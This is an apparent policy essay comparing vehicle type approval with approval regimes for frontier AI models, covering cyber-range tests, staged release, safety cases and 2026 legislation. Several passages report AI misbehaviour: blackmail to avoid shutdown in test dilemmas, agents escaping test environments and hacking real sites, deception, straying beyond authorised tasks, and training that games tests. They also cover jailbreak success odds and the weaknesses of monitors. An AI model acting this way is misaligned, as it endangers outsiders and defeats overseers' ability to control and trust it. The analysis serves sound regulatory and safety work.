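| Condition | Likely effect, compared with a user of the public service attacking a real company |
|---|---|
| The models ran without their cyber safeguards | Easier, since refusals or monitoring might stop a public user |
| Automated protection, but no security staff or incident response | Easier, since nobody reacted to 15 hours of activity |
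| A router error let the models pose as computers inside the network | Easier, since they could skip breaking into the outer systems |
| One Windows security feature was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Easier against a company with up-to-date protection |
| A small network with no cloud services, real users or outdated systems | Unclear, since it had less to search but also fewer weaknesses |
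| No human help, and a limited budget | Harder |

The router error matters because it gave the models access that AISI hadn't intended. A run with the router repaired would show how much they depended on it, which the number of runs can't show. If the 12 runs were independent, 12 successes would mean with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra solves this range at least 78% of the time. But all 12 were attempts on the same network. An inspector would want to change the network, just as vehicle inspectors change the speed and the gap when they test a cut-in.

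The result is still strong evidence about the model itself. Someone who stole GPT-6.2 Astra, or got past its safeguards completely, would have a tool that can break into a fairly well-protected network without help. In August 2026, before the release, OpenAI said Astra's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the model reaching the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal, which is close to what AISI asked the models to do.

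As AISI says in the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the test gives little evidence of what an ordinary user could do with the public service. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It published the results only after GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market, whereas a vehicle authority needs its test results by the time it decides.

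To decide on the service, the authority would have to repeat the test with the safeguards on and with skilled people trying to get round them. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use wording designed to defeat a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with ten different attempts would get through at least once about 59% of the time. But an attack takes more than one answer. An agent that works for 15 hours gives the monitoring system many chances to detect it, and the developer can close the account. Only a test of the whole service over a whole attack would show which effect is larger.

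### Why results for models don't cover the gaps between tests

Inspectors can predict a car's braking at 50 km/h from tests at 40 and 60 because they know how speed determines the result. Nobody has found a quantity that can be used to predict an AI model's behavior in the same way.

What human experts find difficult is evidently a poor guide to which tasks these models will fail, and a model that fails most medium tasks may not fail more of the hard ones. In Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of easy challenges, 15% of medium ones and 17% of hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. Chance may explain part of this, especially if there were few challenges at each level. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, "Elite". An authority that had seen only this result might have concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not break into well-defended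 targets, but the model then broke into AISI's hardened network in every completed run.

Results can also fail to carry over to new examples of the same task. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older vulnerabilities in training, or the newer ones may be harder.

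Inspectors also can't safely infer how one version of a model will perform from the results of others. On AISI's range, the success rate rose from 0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. The earlier model's failures didn't show how close it was to succeeding, because the range has a single goal that a model either reaches or doesn't. Ranges that record how far each attempt got would give an authority more warning.

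Training makes the problem worse because a developer can use it to improve a test result without improving the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at the AI company Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of their experiments used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

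Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that resembled the test and showed the assistant behaving well. This reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Adding good ethical reasoning to the examples reduced it to about 3%, and using more of these examples reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which used other situations. Anthropic had used this kind of training for its released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

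A different kind of training generalised better. The team trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These conversations were quite unlike the test, where the AI itself has to act. They improved the test score by the same amount with about a twenty-eighth of the training data, and the model also did better in an automated audit. Good behaviour can therefore extend to untested situations. This is a problem for an authority that relies on the test, because both kinds of training can produce the same score while only one makes the model much safer in other situations.

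Carmakers can tune a system to a known test too, which is one reason the authority picks the values. With a model, varying the details of a known scenario isn't enough, since training on similar scenarios may have covered all the variations. The authority should hold back some scenarios of a quite different kind and ask the developer whether its training data included anything resembling the published tests. It should then compare the model's scores on the familiar and unfamiliar scenarios. If the model misbehaves 1% of the time on the familiar ones and 10% of the time on the unfamiliar ones, the 10% figure is the better guide to untested situations. The authority would also have to replace its hidden scenarios regularly, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can read every scenario the authority sends.

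Even results from hidden scenarios can be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested, so they need the same check for test detection as simulated results.

### Staged release as a road trial

Road tests expose a vehicle to situations that nobody planned, and a staged release can do the same for a model. The developer's own staff use the model first. OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before internal use, as well as tests of whether it resisted jailbreaks that had worked in the past. An authority could then allow a trial with a few thousand outside users and then a larger one, and set in advance the conditions for moving from each stage to the next.

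The hypothetical chat service described earlier is allowed at most one serious harmful output per 10 million conversations. If 10,000 vetted users each had five conversations a day for 30 days, the trial would cover 1.5 million conversations. If none contained a serious harmful output, the authority could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 500,000, which is still 20 times the limit. A trial with a million conversations a day would reach 30 million in a month, enough to support the overall limit if none contained a serious harmful output. But only 300,000 of these would be medical, so the authority could conclude only that the medical rate is below one in 100,000, which is 100 times the limit for medical conversations.

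At full scale, the service would handle 30 million conversations in about seven hours. Public use would produce more evidence in its first day than the trial did in a month, but some users might already have been harmed. Trials are better suited to finding common problems. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would turn up about 15 times even in the small trial, if someone recognised it.

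Road testers can learn more from each hour by driving where other vehicles are likely to cut in. A developer could likewise recruit trial users whose work produces difficult conversations, such as pharmacists and crisis counsellors. Vetted users are unlikely to attack the service, so the authority should also pay specialists to attack it during the trial, using ordinary accounts that the developer can't identify as theirs.

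Those accounts need to cover each group that the service treats differently. OpenAI extends its monitoring of accounts it considers higher-risk and makes the model refuse a wider range of cyber requests from them. A trial with only trusted customers would therefore not test how well these restrictions work or whether the developer applies them to the right accounts.

Extra protection during the trial can also distort the results. A developer might have a person approve every risky action by an agent, much as a safety driver sits in a test car ready to take over. That protects outsiders, but the trial then tests the agent together with its supervisor. The authority should count each intervention by the supervisor as a probable failure of the agent, and shouldn't approve unsupervised use based on a trial with frequent interventions.

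A staged release also requires that the developer be able to withdraw the model. The developer of a hosted model can do this by shutting off access. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the release cannot start with a small group of users. The best an authority can do is require a trial as a hosted service before publication, with safeguards removed for the paid specialists, since users of the published model could remove them too.

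### Tests that put other people at risk

The EU rules allow road tests only if testers can carry them out safely and without any risk to other road users. On the track, tests must not endanger the people running them. These requirements are fairly easy to meet with a car because it can't leave a fenced track unnoticed and harm people far away.

AI developers failed to meet a comparable standard in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. Many of the companies' researchers think there may have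 been hundreds or even thousands of such escapes over the summer. Nobody seems to have a reliable count, which is a sign of how poorly developers were monitoring their tests.

Outside evaluators had incidents too. OpenAI describes one at Irregular, which notified OpenAI on 29 July. Irregular had asked models to find hidden information in a simulated environment and told them they had no internet access. A configuration error gave them access, and the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, so a model reached a real site while trying to complete the exercise. OpenAI also describes activity during tests by AISI, which helped to identify and investigate it. An authority that runs its own tests would have to accept the same duty of care as the companies it supervises.

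Simple checks could have prevented the mix-up at Irregular. Testers can try to reach an outside address before they start. They can also give fictional targets names that internet standards reserve for testing, which never lead to a real site. The EU vehicle rules already require testers to verify that the system is in the intended condition before a test. For AI, this check should also cover the test environment, because configuration errors exposed an outsider in Irregular's exercise and made the result from AISI's Zero Energy range harder to interpret.

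In October 2026, three US agencies, including CAISSI, responded to the escapes with voluntary guidance. They advise developers to strengthen the technical barriers around test environments, invite independent auditors to examine them, and write policies on when to shut down a test or a model. They also recommend that senior executives be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and that testers search for hidden messages agents may have left for one another.

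The agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to watch the models. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that month that developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitoring because their tests produce more data than people can read. But human reviewers can still control the few connections through which an agent could escape, and stop the test if one opens unexpectedly.

An approval procedure for frontier AI would have to change the vehicle rule that tests must pose no risk to others. The authority needs tests with safeguards off to learn what a model can do, and these tests are most dangerous with the most capable models. An outside evaluator that doesn't hold the weights also has to stay connected to the developer's servers, so it can't isolate the test completely. The authority should therefore approve the test environment before it allows the test. Human specialists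 would try to break out of the environment first, and then an older model whose abilities are known would try. The new model would run there only if both had failed.

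## Combining the evidence into one decision

By now the authority has an audit report, many simulated results, a smaller set from tests it watched, and perhaps the record of a trial. It can't add these up into a score, because a braking distance and an auditor's opinion of a company's fault tracking have no common unit. Instead, the manufacturer brings them together in a safety case, which sets out its claims about the system and why the evidence supports each one.

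### From evidence to claims

A safety case starts with the claim the authority has to accept and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to check. It also includes an argument for why each piece of evidence supports a particular claim.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its robotaxi avoids every cut-in that it must avoid under the EU formula. This is true only if four other claims are true. Traffic data support the claim that the scenario list contains the kinds of cut-in that happen in the operating domain. Simulation and road tests support the claim that the car notices the other vehicle in time, track tests that it brakes hard enough, and the audit that no later software change undermines the other three. To rely on the simulation, the manufacturer has to explain why a simulated motorcycle at dusk is as hard to see as a real one. If the credibility assessment shows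 that it isn't, the authority knows which claim has lost its support.

Under the draft UN Regulation No. 185, assessors examine the pillars together. According to *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing software, they check whether the virtual, track and road tests combined cover enough situations to support the claims. The manufacturer has to state how it measures coverage and what target it set. Evidence from one pillar can close a gap in another. Coverage refers both to the scenarios in a test and to the abilities the ADS demonstrates in it. For example, a manufacturer could simulate 10,000 roundabouts without testing whether the ADS gives way, if no other vehicle ever approached.

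The hardest claim for the hypothetical chat service is that nobody can use it to get substantial help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. A safety case might divide that claim as follows.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What the argument has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The threat models include the attackers who matter | Hazard analysis by specialists, reports of past misuse | Other routes to the same harm are less promising |
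| The service withstands those attackers | The six-week attack by 20 specialists | A real attacker wouldn't do much better |
| The tests concern the service people will use | Configuration identifiers in the test logs | The model behaves the same way when it recognises a test |
| The developer would notice a successful attack and stop it | Drills, audit records | Monitoring still works at 100 million conversations a day |

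The evidence in the second column is fairly easy to produce. A sceptical assessor would spend most of the time on the third column.

When UN experts finished the draft, they were still working out how far assessors may go in questioning a manufacturer's evidence. In April 2026 the engineering body SAE International proposed letting assessors name situations missing from the manufacturer's tests and request evidence about them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, assessors could also vary a test's starting conditions and ask what the ADS does outside its operating domain. The European Commission suggested, also according to GlobalAutoRegs, that assessors use the claims in the safety case to choose their own confirmatory tests. An AI authority could do the same by finding the claim that most of the others depend on and testing it hardest.

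According to GlobalAutoRegs, another SAE proposal would have confirmatory tests verify that the manufacturer's testing is "accurate", which replaced "trustworthy" in the text. The narrower word is better because inspectors who repeat a braking test and get the same distance have confirmed only the distance. They still don't know whether the manufacturer tested the right things.

### What a clean test record can prove

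The arithmetic behind the three million hours of test driving applies to any independent trials. If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

Showing that a system meets a very low limit takes a great deal of data. For the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, it takes 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred cars driving day and night. For the chat service's limit of one serious harmful output per 10 million conversations, it takes 30 million conversations without such an output, and they have to be representative of what users will ask. The separate limit for medical conversations requires 30 million medical conversations. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need 47 million conversations.

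Such a test would also reject many good systems. An ADS that is twice as safe as the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death. To have a 90% chance, it would have to be about 28 times as safe as the limit. An authority that relied only on a clean record would turn away most systems that deserve approval, and manufacturers might not be able to afford to apply at all.

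A safety case can reduce the amount of testing by dividing the claim. The chat service's developer might argue that a user sees a dangerous medical answer only if the model writes one and the output filter misses it. Suppose the model gets through 30,000 medical conversations without a dangerous answer, and the filter catches all of 3,000 dangerous answers in a separate test. The model's failure rate is then below one in 10,000 and the filter's below one in 1,000. Multiplied together, they give one in 10 million, from 33,000 tests instead of 30 million. (The confidence that both bounds hold drops to about 90%.)

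If the model writes one dangerous answer in every 10,000 conversations, collecting 3,000 of them takes 30 million conversations, which is the number the developer was trying to avoid. The developer will have to generate the answers another way, perhaps by using a model without safety training. A filter may catch those crude answers more easily than the real model's plausible mistakes. The test can replace the 30 million conversations only if the two kinds of answer are alike, so the authority should examine the developer's argument that they are.

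### Defects that every pillar misses

Several pillars are better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three pillars misses a certain kind of dangerous defect 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time.

Suppose instead that a common cause defeats all three pillars at once in 5% of cases, and that their errors are independent in the remaining 95%. The chance that all three miss the defect becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times the 0.1% expected if their errors were always independent. Someone who checked the pillars one at a time would hardly notice the change, since each would miss 14.5% of defects instead of 10%. Adding a fourth pillar of the same quality would lower the combined figure only to 5.0%, while halving how often the common cause occurs would lower it to 2.6%.

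With frontier models, several things could plausibly make more than one pillar fail at once. A model that recognises tests, as Volkswagen's software did, may behave well both in simulation and when inspectors are watching. If developers use the same language model to grade simulated conversations, score the authority's tests and monitor the trial, a harm that the grader can't recognise will go undetected in all three. And, as in vehicle approval, a harm that nobody thought of when drawing up the list of scenarios won't be simulated or tested, and the people monitoring the trial won't be looking for it.

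The 5% is only an illustration, and nobody seems to know the real figure for any frontier model. An authority could estimate it by having an independent team train 100 versions of a model, each with a different hidden flaw, and put them all through the three pillars. If the pillars were independent and each missed 10% of flaws, the authority would expect about 0.1 of the 100 flaws to escape all three. If five escaped, the pillars would clearly share a weakness, and those five flaws would help to identify it. This would be expensive, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. A cheaper first step would be to have people grade a sample of each pillar's results.

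### Judgement in place of pass marks

The 2026 UN rules rely more on this kind of argument, together with the management system and monitoring, than on strict tests with pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the January draft. The draft requires, for example, that the ADS's driving must not cause a collision, but it sets no quantitative requirements. An assessor therefore has no equivalent of the EU's cut-in formula and its gap of 27 metres.

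When NHTSA asked for comments, Consumer Reports (2026) objected that comparing an ADS to a competent and careful human driver isn't enough without objective criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most vehicles sold in the United States, raised the same objection and quoted NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards don't yet exist.

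Consumer Reports, however, worries that manufacturers will face too little scrutiny, and that safety cases will become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless an independent party assesses them. The Alliance has the opposite worry, that the authority could keep asking for more, because the draft doesn't say how many scenarios are enough, how long a review may take or how a manufacturer can appeal. It would rather have regulators review documents and audit companies than decide on approval before deployment. It still supported the UN regulation.

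The Alliance also says that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases at the depth the draft expects. It has an interest in saying so, since it opposes review before deployment in the United States. But the UN's own work suggests that the Alliance may be partly right. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper of September 2026 found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 had no matching instructions for assessing them, and that some instructions had no matching requirement. A workshop on how to apply the rules first met in October, nearly four months after the vote.

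Fixed pass marks wouldn't solve the problem for AI, because developers can train a model to reach them without making it safer elsewhere. But an authority can still set the rules of evidence in advance: the confidence level, how many attackers test the model and for how many weeks, the share of grades that people must check, and the safety margin for simulated results. China has gone some way in this direction with vehicles. Its representative told the UN working party that the national regulation builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

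The authority could also test its own judgement by having two teams assess the same safety cases independently. If the teams often reached opposite decisions, approval would depend mainly on which team assessed the case.

The Alliance also fears that opponents in American lawsuits could obtain a manufacturer's safety analyses and use them as admissions. This concern matters more for AI than it may appear to, because a company that fears this has a reason to leave its doubts out of the safety case, and the authority needs those doubts more than anything else in the file. Legal protection for candid analysis would help, but it could also keep evidence from people the product has injured. A reasonable compromise might protect the developer's written doubts while leaving the test data open to the courts.

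### Safety cases for frontier models and their critics

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Researchers have been adapting them to frontier AI since about 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute has drafted templates for several kinds of argument. The claim in an inability argument is that a model can't do serious harm even if someone asks it to. The claim in a control argument is that the measures around a model would prevent harm even if the model tried to cause it.

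Inability arguments are the simplest, but they apply to fewer and fewer models. After GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardened network in every run, OpenAI could hardly argue that the model is incapable of a serious cyberattack. The company has to rely on its safeguards instead, and a claim about safeguards has to hold against people who are trying to get around them.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise this work from the standpoint of established safety engineering, mainly because frontier safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. A developer tests the finished model, finds nothing alarming and concludes that it is safe. Aircraft engineers also test, but they consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and the tests confirm only some of those decisions. Feakins and colleagues also found a template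 in which evidence directly supports the claim of "no risk" from new kinds of cyberattack, without the argument that should connect the two.

They are right about the missing argument. Their aircraft comparison is harder to apply, because an engineer can explain why a stronger blade survives a bird strike, while AI developers often can't say which training decision produced which behaviour. The Anthropic experiments with two kinds of training showed that a model's history can still change the decision, because the test score alone was not enough to identify the safer model.

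Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are worth writing. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that they harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk, throughout development. They also worry about what engineers call "paper safety", where the document merely endorses a decision the company has already made.

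The danger is real because the developer writes the safety case to get approval. One remedy would be a second document arguing against release. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected such "risk cases", and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history seems a weak reason not to try one for AI, where the developer knows far more about the model than the authority does. A few specialists with access to the same evidence could write a risk case in several weeks, and the assessors would at least see the strongest objections before deciding.

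### Agreeing the criteria before the results are in

Salvador's scheme in *Certified Safe* addresses the same danger by settling the requirements before anyone has seen the final results. It applies to any model whose training would use more computation than a set threshold, and it has two gates.

The developer passes the first gate before training starts. It describes the model and the training schedule, estimates how the model's abilities will develop, and agrees to safety and security measures, which the regulator verifies. The regulator then issues a training authorisation. While the regulator monitors the training, it works with the developer to draw up a "certification basis", a list of specific requirements for legal deployment. The developer also plans experiments to show that the model meets each requirement.

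The second gate comes after training. The developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card that states the conditions under which the developer may offer the model and the safety measures the developer must maintain afterwards.

A certification basis makes it harder to choose the standard to suit the result. A developer that had agreed to a limit of one dangerous answer in 10,000 couldn't decide, after measuring three, that five was acceptable. Drawing up the list during training also lets both sides test the partly trained model first, which is sensible when its abilities are hard to predict. But the developer will know much more about the model than the regulator, and may steer the list towards experiments it expects to pass.

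Salvador acknowledges that writing a complete list of requirements is one of the main challenges, along with designing reliable experiments to test them. A model can meet every requirement and still be dangerous in a way that none of them covers. A safety case partly addresses this gap because it must include an argument that the requirements are sufficient together. An authority would do best to agree on the requirements in advance, ask for a safety case that they are sufficient, and keep the right to add more if a test reveals something unexpected.

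At the training gate, the regulator has little evidence because the model doesn't exist yet. It can examine the company's processes, security and forecasts. The jump from no successes to complete success between two OpenAI models on the UK institute's network suggests that forecasts could be badly wrong. The gate is still useful because a deployment decision comes too late to prevent theft of the finished model or its use inside the company. Salvador lists unsanctioned internal deployment as an enforcement problem.

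### Approval with limits

An authority can grant limited approval instead of full approval or refusal. Under the EU's small-series scheme, for example, a type of fully automated vehicle can get exemptions from some of the ordinary approval rules, provided no more than 1,500 are registered a year.

The cap limits the damage from a mistaken approval. If each vehicle drives 3,000 hours a year, the first 1,500 vehicles drive 4.5 million hours in their first year. At the EU's indicative rate, we would expect about 0.45 deaths in that time. If the ADS is ten times as dangerous, we would expect 4.5. If another 1,500 vehicles join each year, the fleet passes 30 million hours early in its fourth year, which gives the authority the evidence it lacked at the start.

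The European Commission lifted the cap only for automated valet parking, where products were ready for mass production and cars with the feature could now meet the ordinary UN rules for steering and braking. In one of the test scenarios it added, testers place an object in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and at the foot of a ramp. The object is the size of the smallest road user the system can detect. The cap remains for robotaxis, which drive faster and in less confined areas.

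For a hosted AI service, an authority could cap conversations, users or hours of unattended work. The larger trial in the worked example could not rule out a serious failure in one of every 100,000 medical conversations, or ten a day at full scale. If the authority allowed only 10,000 medical conversations a day and an already approved model handled the rest, that rate would produce one failure every ten days, the most the limit permits at full scale. But at that pace the developer would need more than eight years to collect 30 million medical conversations.

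The cap could rise with the evidence instead. After n clean conversations the failure rate is below about 3/n, so a daily cap of n/30 keeps failures to at most one every ten days. Each day without a failure raises the cap by about 3.3%, and the service reaches a million medical conversations a day in about 140 days. This works only if somebody recognises nearly every serious failure and later users ask much the same questions as early users. A failure would lower the cap.

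Caps are less useful against deliberate misuse. If one person in a million wants to build a weapon and could do so with the model's help, a random group of 10,000 users has a 1% chance of including such a person, while 100 million users would include about a hundred. But such a person would try harder than most to be among the 10,000, so the protection comes mainly from vetting users. A cap on users also doesn't prevent an agent from escaping during the developer's own tests.

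An authority can also approve only the parts of a service that the safety case supports. If the evidence about conversations is sound but the evidence about agents is weak, it can approve the service without the tools that agents need. When it does, it should record what the developer must show to have those tools added and when any temporary approval expires. Otherwise, a temporary approval could easily become permanent once millions of people depended on the product.

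### GPT-6.1 Astra, a refusal by the developer

Frontier developers sometimes reject their own models. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

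In vehicle approval, this would be the manufacturer's own decision that a system isn't ready for assessment, and the authority might never hear of it. Such a decision has some advantages, because a company can act within days and on evidence that a public authority might struggle to defend in court. For OpenAI, the decision also meant giving up a planned release in a competitive market.

But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so it could also have changed the standard. One refusal shows that the company's process can stop a release. An outsider would also need to see the models that passed by a narrow margin to find out whether the process stops the right releases. A decision against release doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model internally.

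An authority would also need to know about earlier failures when a developer submitted a new version. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe model 5% of the time. A developer that keeps adjusting and retesting the model has a 40% chance of at least one pass in ten attempts, even if no version is safer than the first. Applicants should therefore report each version that failed and what they changed afterwards, and the authority should test the next version with scenarios the developer hasn't seen. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, the authority would have asked whether the company had corrected the deception or only trained the model to do better on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

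## Who can grant, refuse or withdraw an approval

OpenAI itself chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. In Europe, a public authority can refuse to approve a carmaker's ADS. Few governments can refuse to approve a frontier model, though several can act against one after its release. American lawmakers are now arguing about which of these powers the government should have.

### National authorities and mutual recognition

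Each EU country has an approval authority, such as the RDW in the Netherlands. The manufacturer chooses which one to apply to. If that authority grants the approval, the other countries must accept it. The technical service that runs or witnesses the tests is often a private company, and the manufacturer usually pays it.

The 1958 Agreement extends this mutual recognition beyond the EU. Once draft UN Regulation No. 185 takes effect, an approval that Japan grants under it will be valid in every country that applies the regulation. Some of the agreement's 62 parties may not apply it.

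The 1998 agreement has no mutual recognition, so a Japanese approval would not relieve a manufacturer of certifying its vehicles against American standards.

Only the authority that granted an approval can withdraw it. If another country finds a dangerous fault, it can stop sales at home and notify that authority, but it can't cancel the approval for everyone else.

### Choosing a lenient authority

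Mutual recognition exposes every country to the least careful authority a manufacturer can choose. Suppose nine of ten authorities wrongly approve 2% of unsafe designs, while the tenth approves 10%. If manufacturers spread their applications evenly, 2.8% of unsafe designs are approved. If they all apply to the tenth authority, 10% are approved, and the other nine countries have to admit those vehicles too.

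A dispute over Fiat Chrysler showed how hard it is for one country to correct another's approval decision. In 2016 German officials reported that some of the company's diesel cars cut back their exhaust treatment after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official test. The company and Italy, which had approved the cars, rejected the accusation. Germany couldn't withdraw an Italian approval, so it asked the European Commission to step in. The Commission opened legal proceedings against Italy in 2017.

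Under tighter EU rules that took effect in September 2020, the Commission can test cars itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. The rules also bar a manufacturer from applying for the same type in more than one country, so it can't simply try another authority after a refusal. It can still choose where to apply, but that choice doesn't by itself show that it wants a lenient authority, since it may prefer one for its language or experience.

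The temptation would be stronger with frontier models. A developer can serve customers in many countries from one data centre, and a small country might offer quick approvals to attract its offices. Governments could reduce the risk by making their own decisions while recognising one another's tests. A British test of whether a model can break into a network is just as informative to regulators in Brussels. The developer would still need several approvals, so one lenient authority couldn't give it access to every market.

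### What governments can do in December 2026

The table covers powers over the release of a frontier model. It leaves out general laws, such as those on fraud or product liability.

| Government | Require tests | See results | Block release | Restrict the model afterwards | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Yes | No approval step | Yes, up to withdrawal from the market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
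| US federal government | By agreement | By agreement | In practice, through requests and export controls | Yes, through export controls | For breaking export controls |
| California, New York, Illinois | No fixed tests, but Illinois requires outside audits | Mainly through published reports | No | No | Yes; in California, up to $1 million per violation |
| UK | No | By agreement | No | No | No |
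| China | Yes, a security assessment | Yes | Yes, for public services | Yes | Yes |

China's security assessment comes closest to type approval, but a service could pass it without anyone having examined whether it helps with biological weapons.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Developers don't need permission to release a model, so the Commission has more power after release than before it, while a vehicle authority has power both before and after a vehicle goes on sale.

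The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Agents at both companies had escaped from their test environments. However, The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act exempts research, including such tests. If they are right, the Commission has little power over a dangerous model until the developer puts it on the market.

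British ministers have no comparable law. The UK AI Security Institute tests models with developers' permission. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that such principles should come before a British bill.

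The three American state laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois also requires independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the law's main distinguishing feature. A state can punish a developer for breaking these rules, but a developer that follows them can still release a model the state considers dangerous.

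### American approval without a statute

No US federal law requires approval, but in 2026 the government began to act as if one did. On 12 June Anthropic halted access to two models because of export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). LawAI, a legal research group, calls this an abrupt "de facto licensing regime" and argues that Congress urgently needs to write a proper one.

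OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported in July that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. The think tank treats this as de facto government approval.

Officials were also preparing a voluntary framework for testing models before release. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including the review process, which models the framework covered and whether it was truly voluntary. By December the White House had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

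This informal system can work quickly, as the June halt showed. But unlike a carmaker that is refused approval, a developer that agrees to a "request" has no decision to appeal. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the government held a model back because of a test result or for political reasons.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put much of this into law. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, H.R. 9925. It was introduced on 23 July and then went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

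One clause bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the statement only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. The developer must also publish a report on each new model by the time of release, though nobody has to approve the report.

The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would assess whether the company's safety framework and practices keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The verifier resembles the auditor of a vehicle manufacturer's safety management system, except that a bad report wouldn't automatically stop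 a release.

Under the bill, a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A model that speeds up drug research could therefore carry more risk than one that writes advertisements. The vehicle rules have no such trade-off, so a robotaxi can't be allowed to kill more people because it is more convenient. The bill's approach may be sensible, but a verifier would have to estimate both the benefits and the probability of a catastrophe, and the developer would have good reason to be optimistic about the benefits.

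The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in similar form, unless the source is another general-purpose AI model. Developers therefore can't count their competitors' models as part of the baseline.

But the harm must come from a single incident and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If a chat service gave fatal medical advice to 3,000 people in separate conversations, their deaths would fall outside the definition. An earlier federal draft lacked the single-incident condition, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill thus doesn't cover the frequent, countable harms for which the vehicle method works best.

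The commerce secretary could stop a model if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure has several steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
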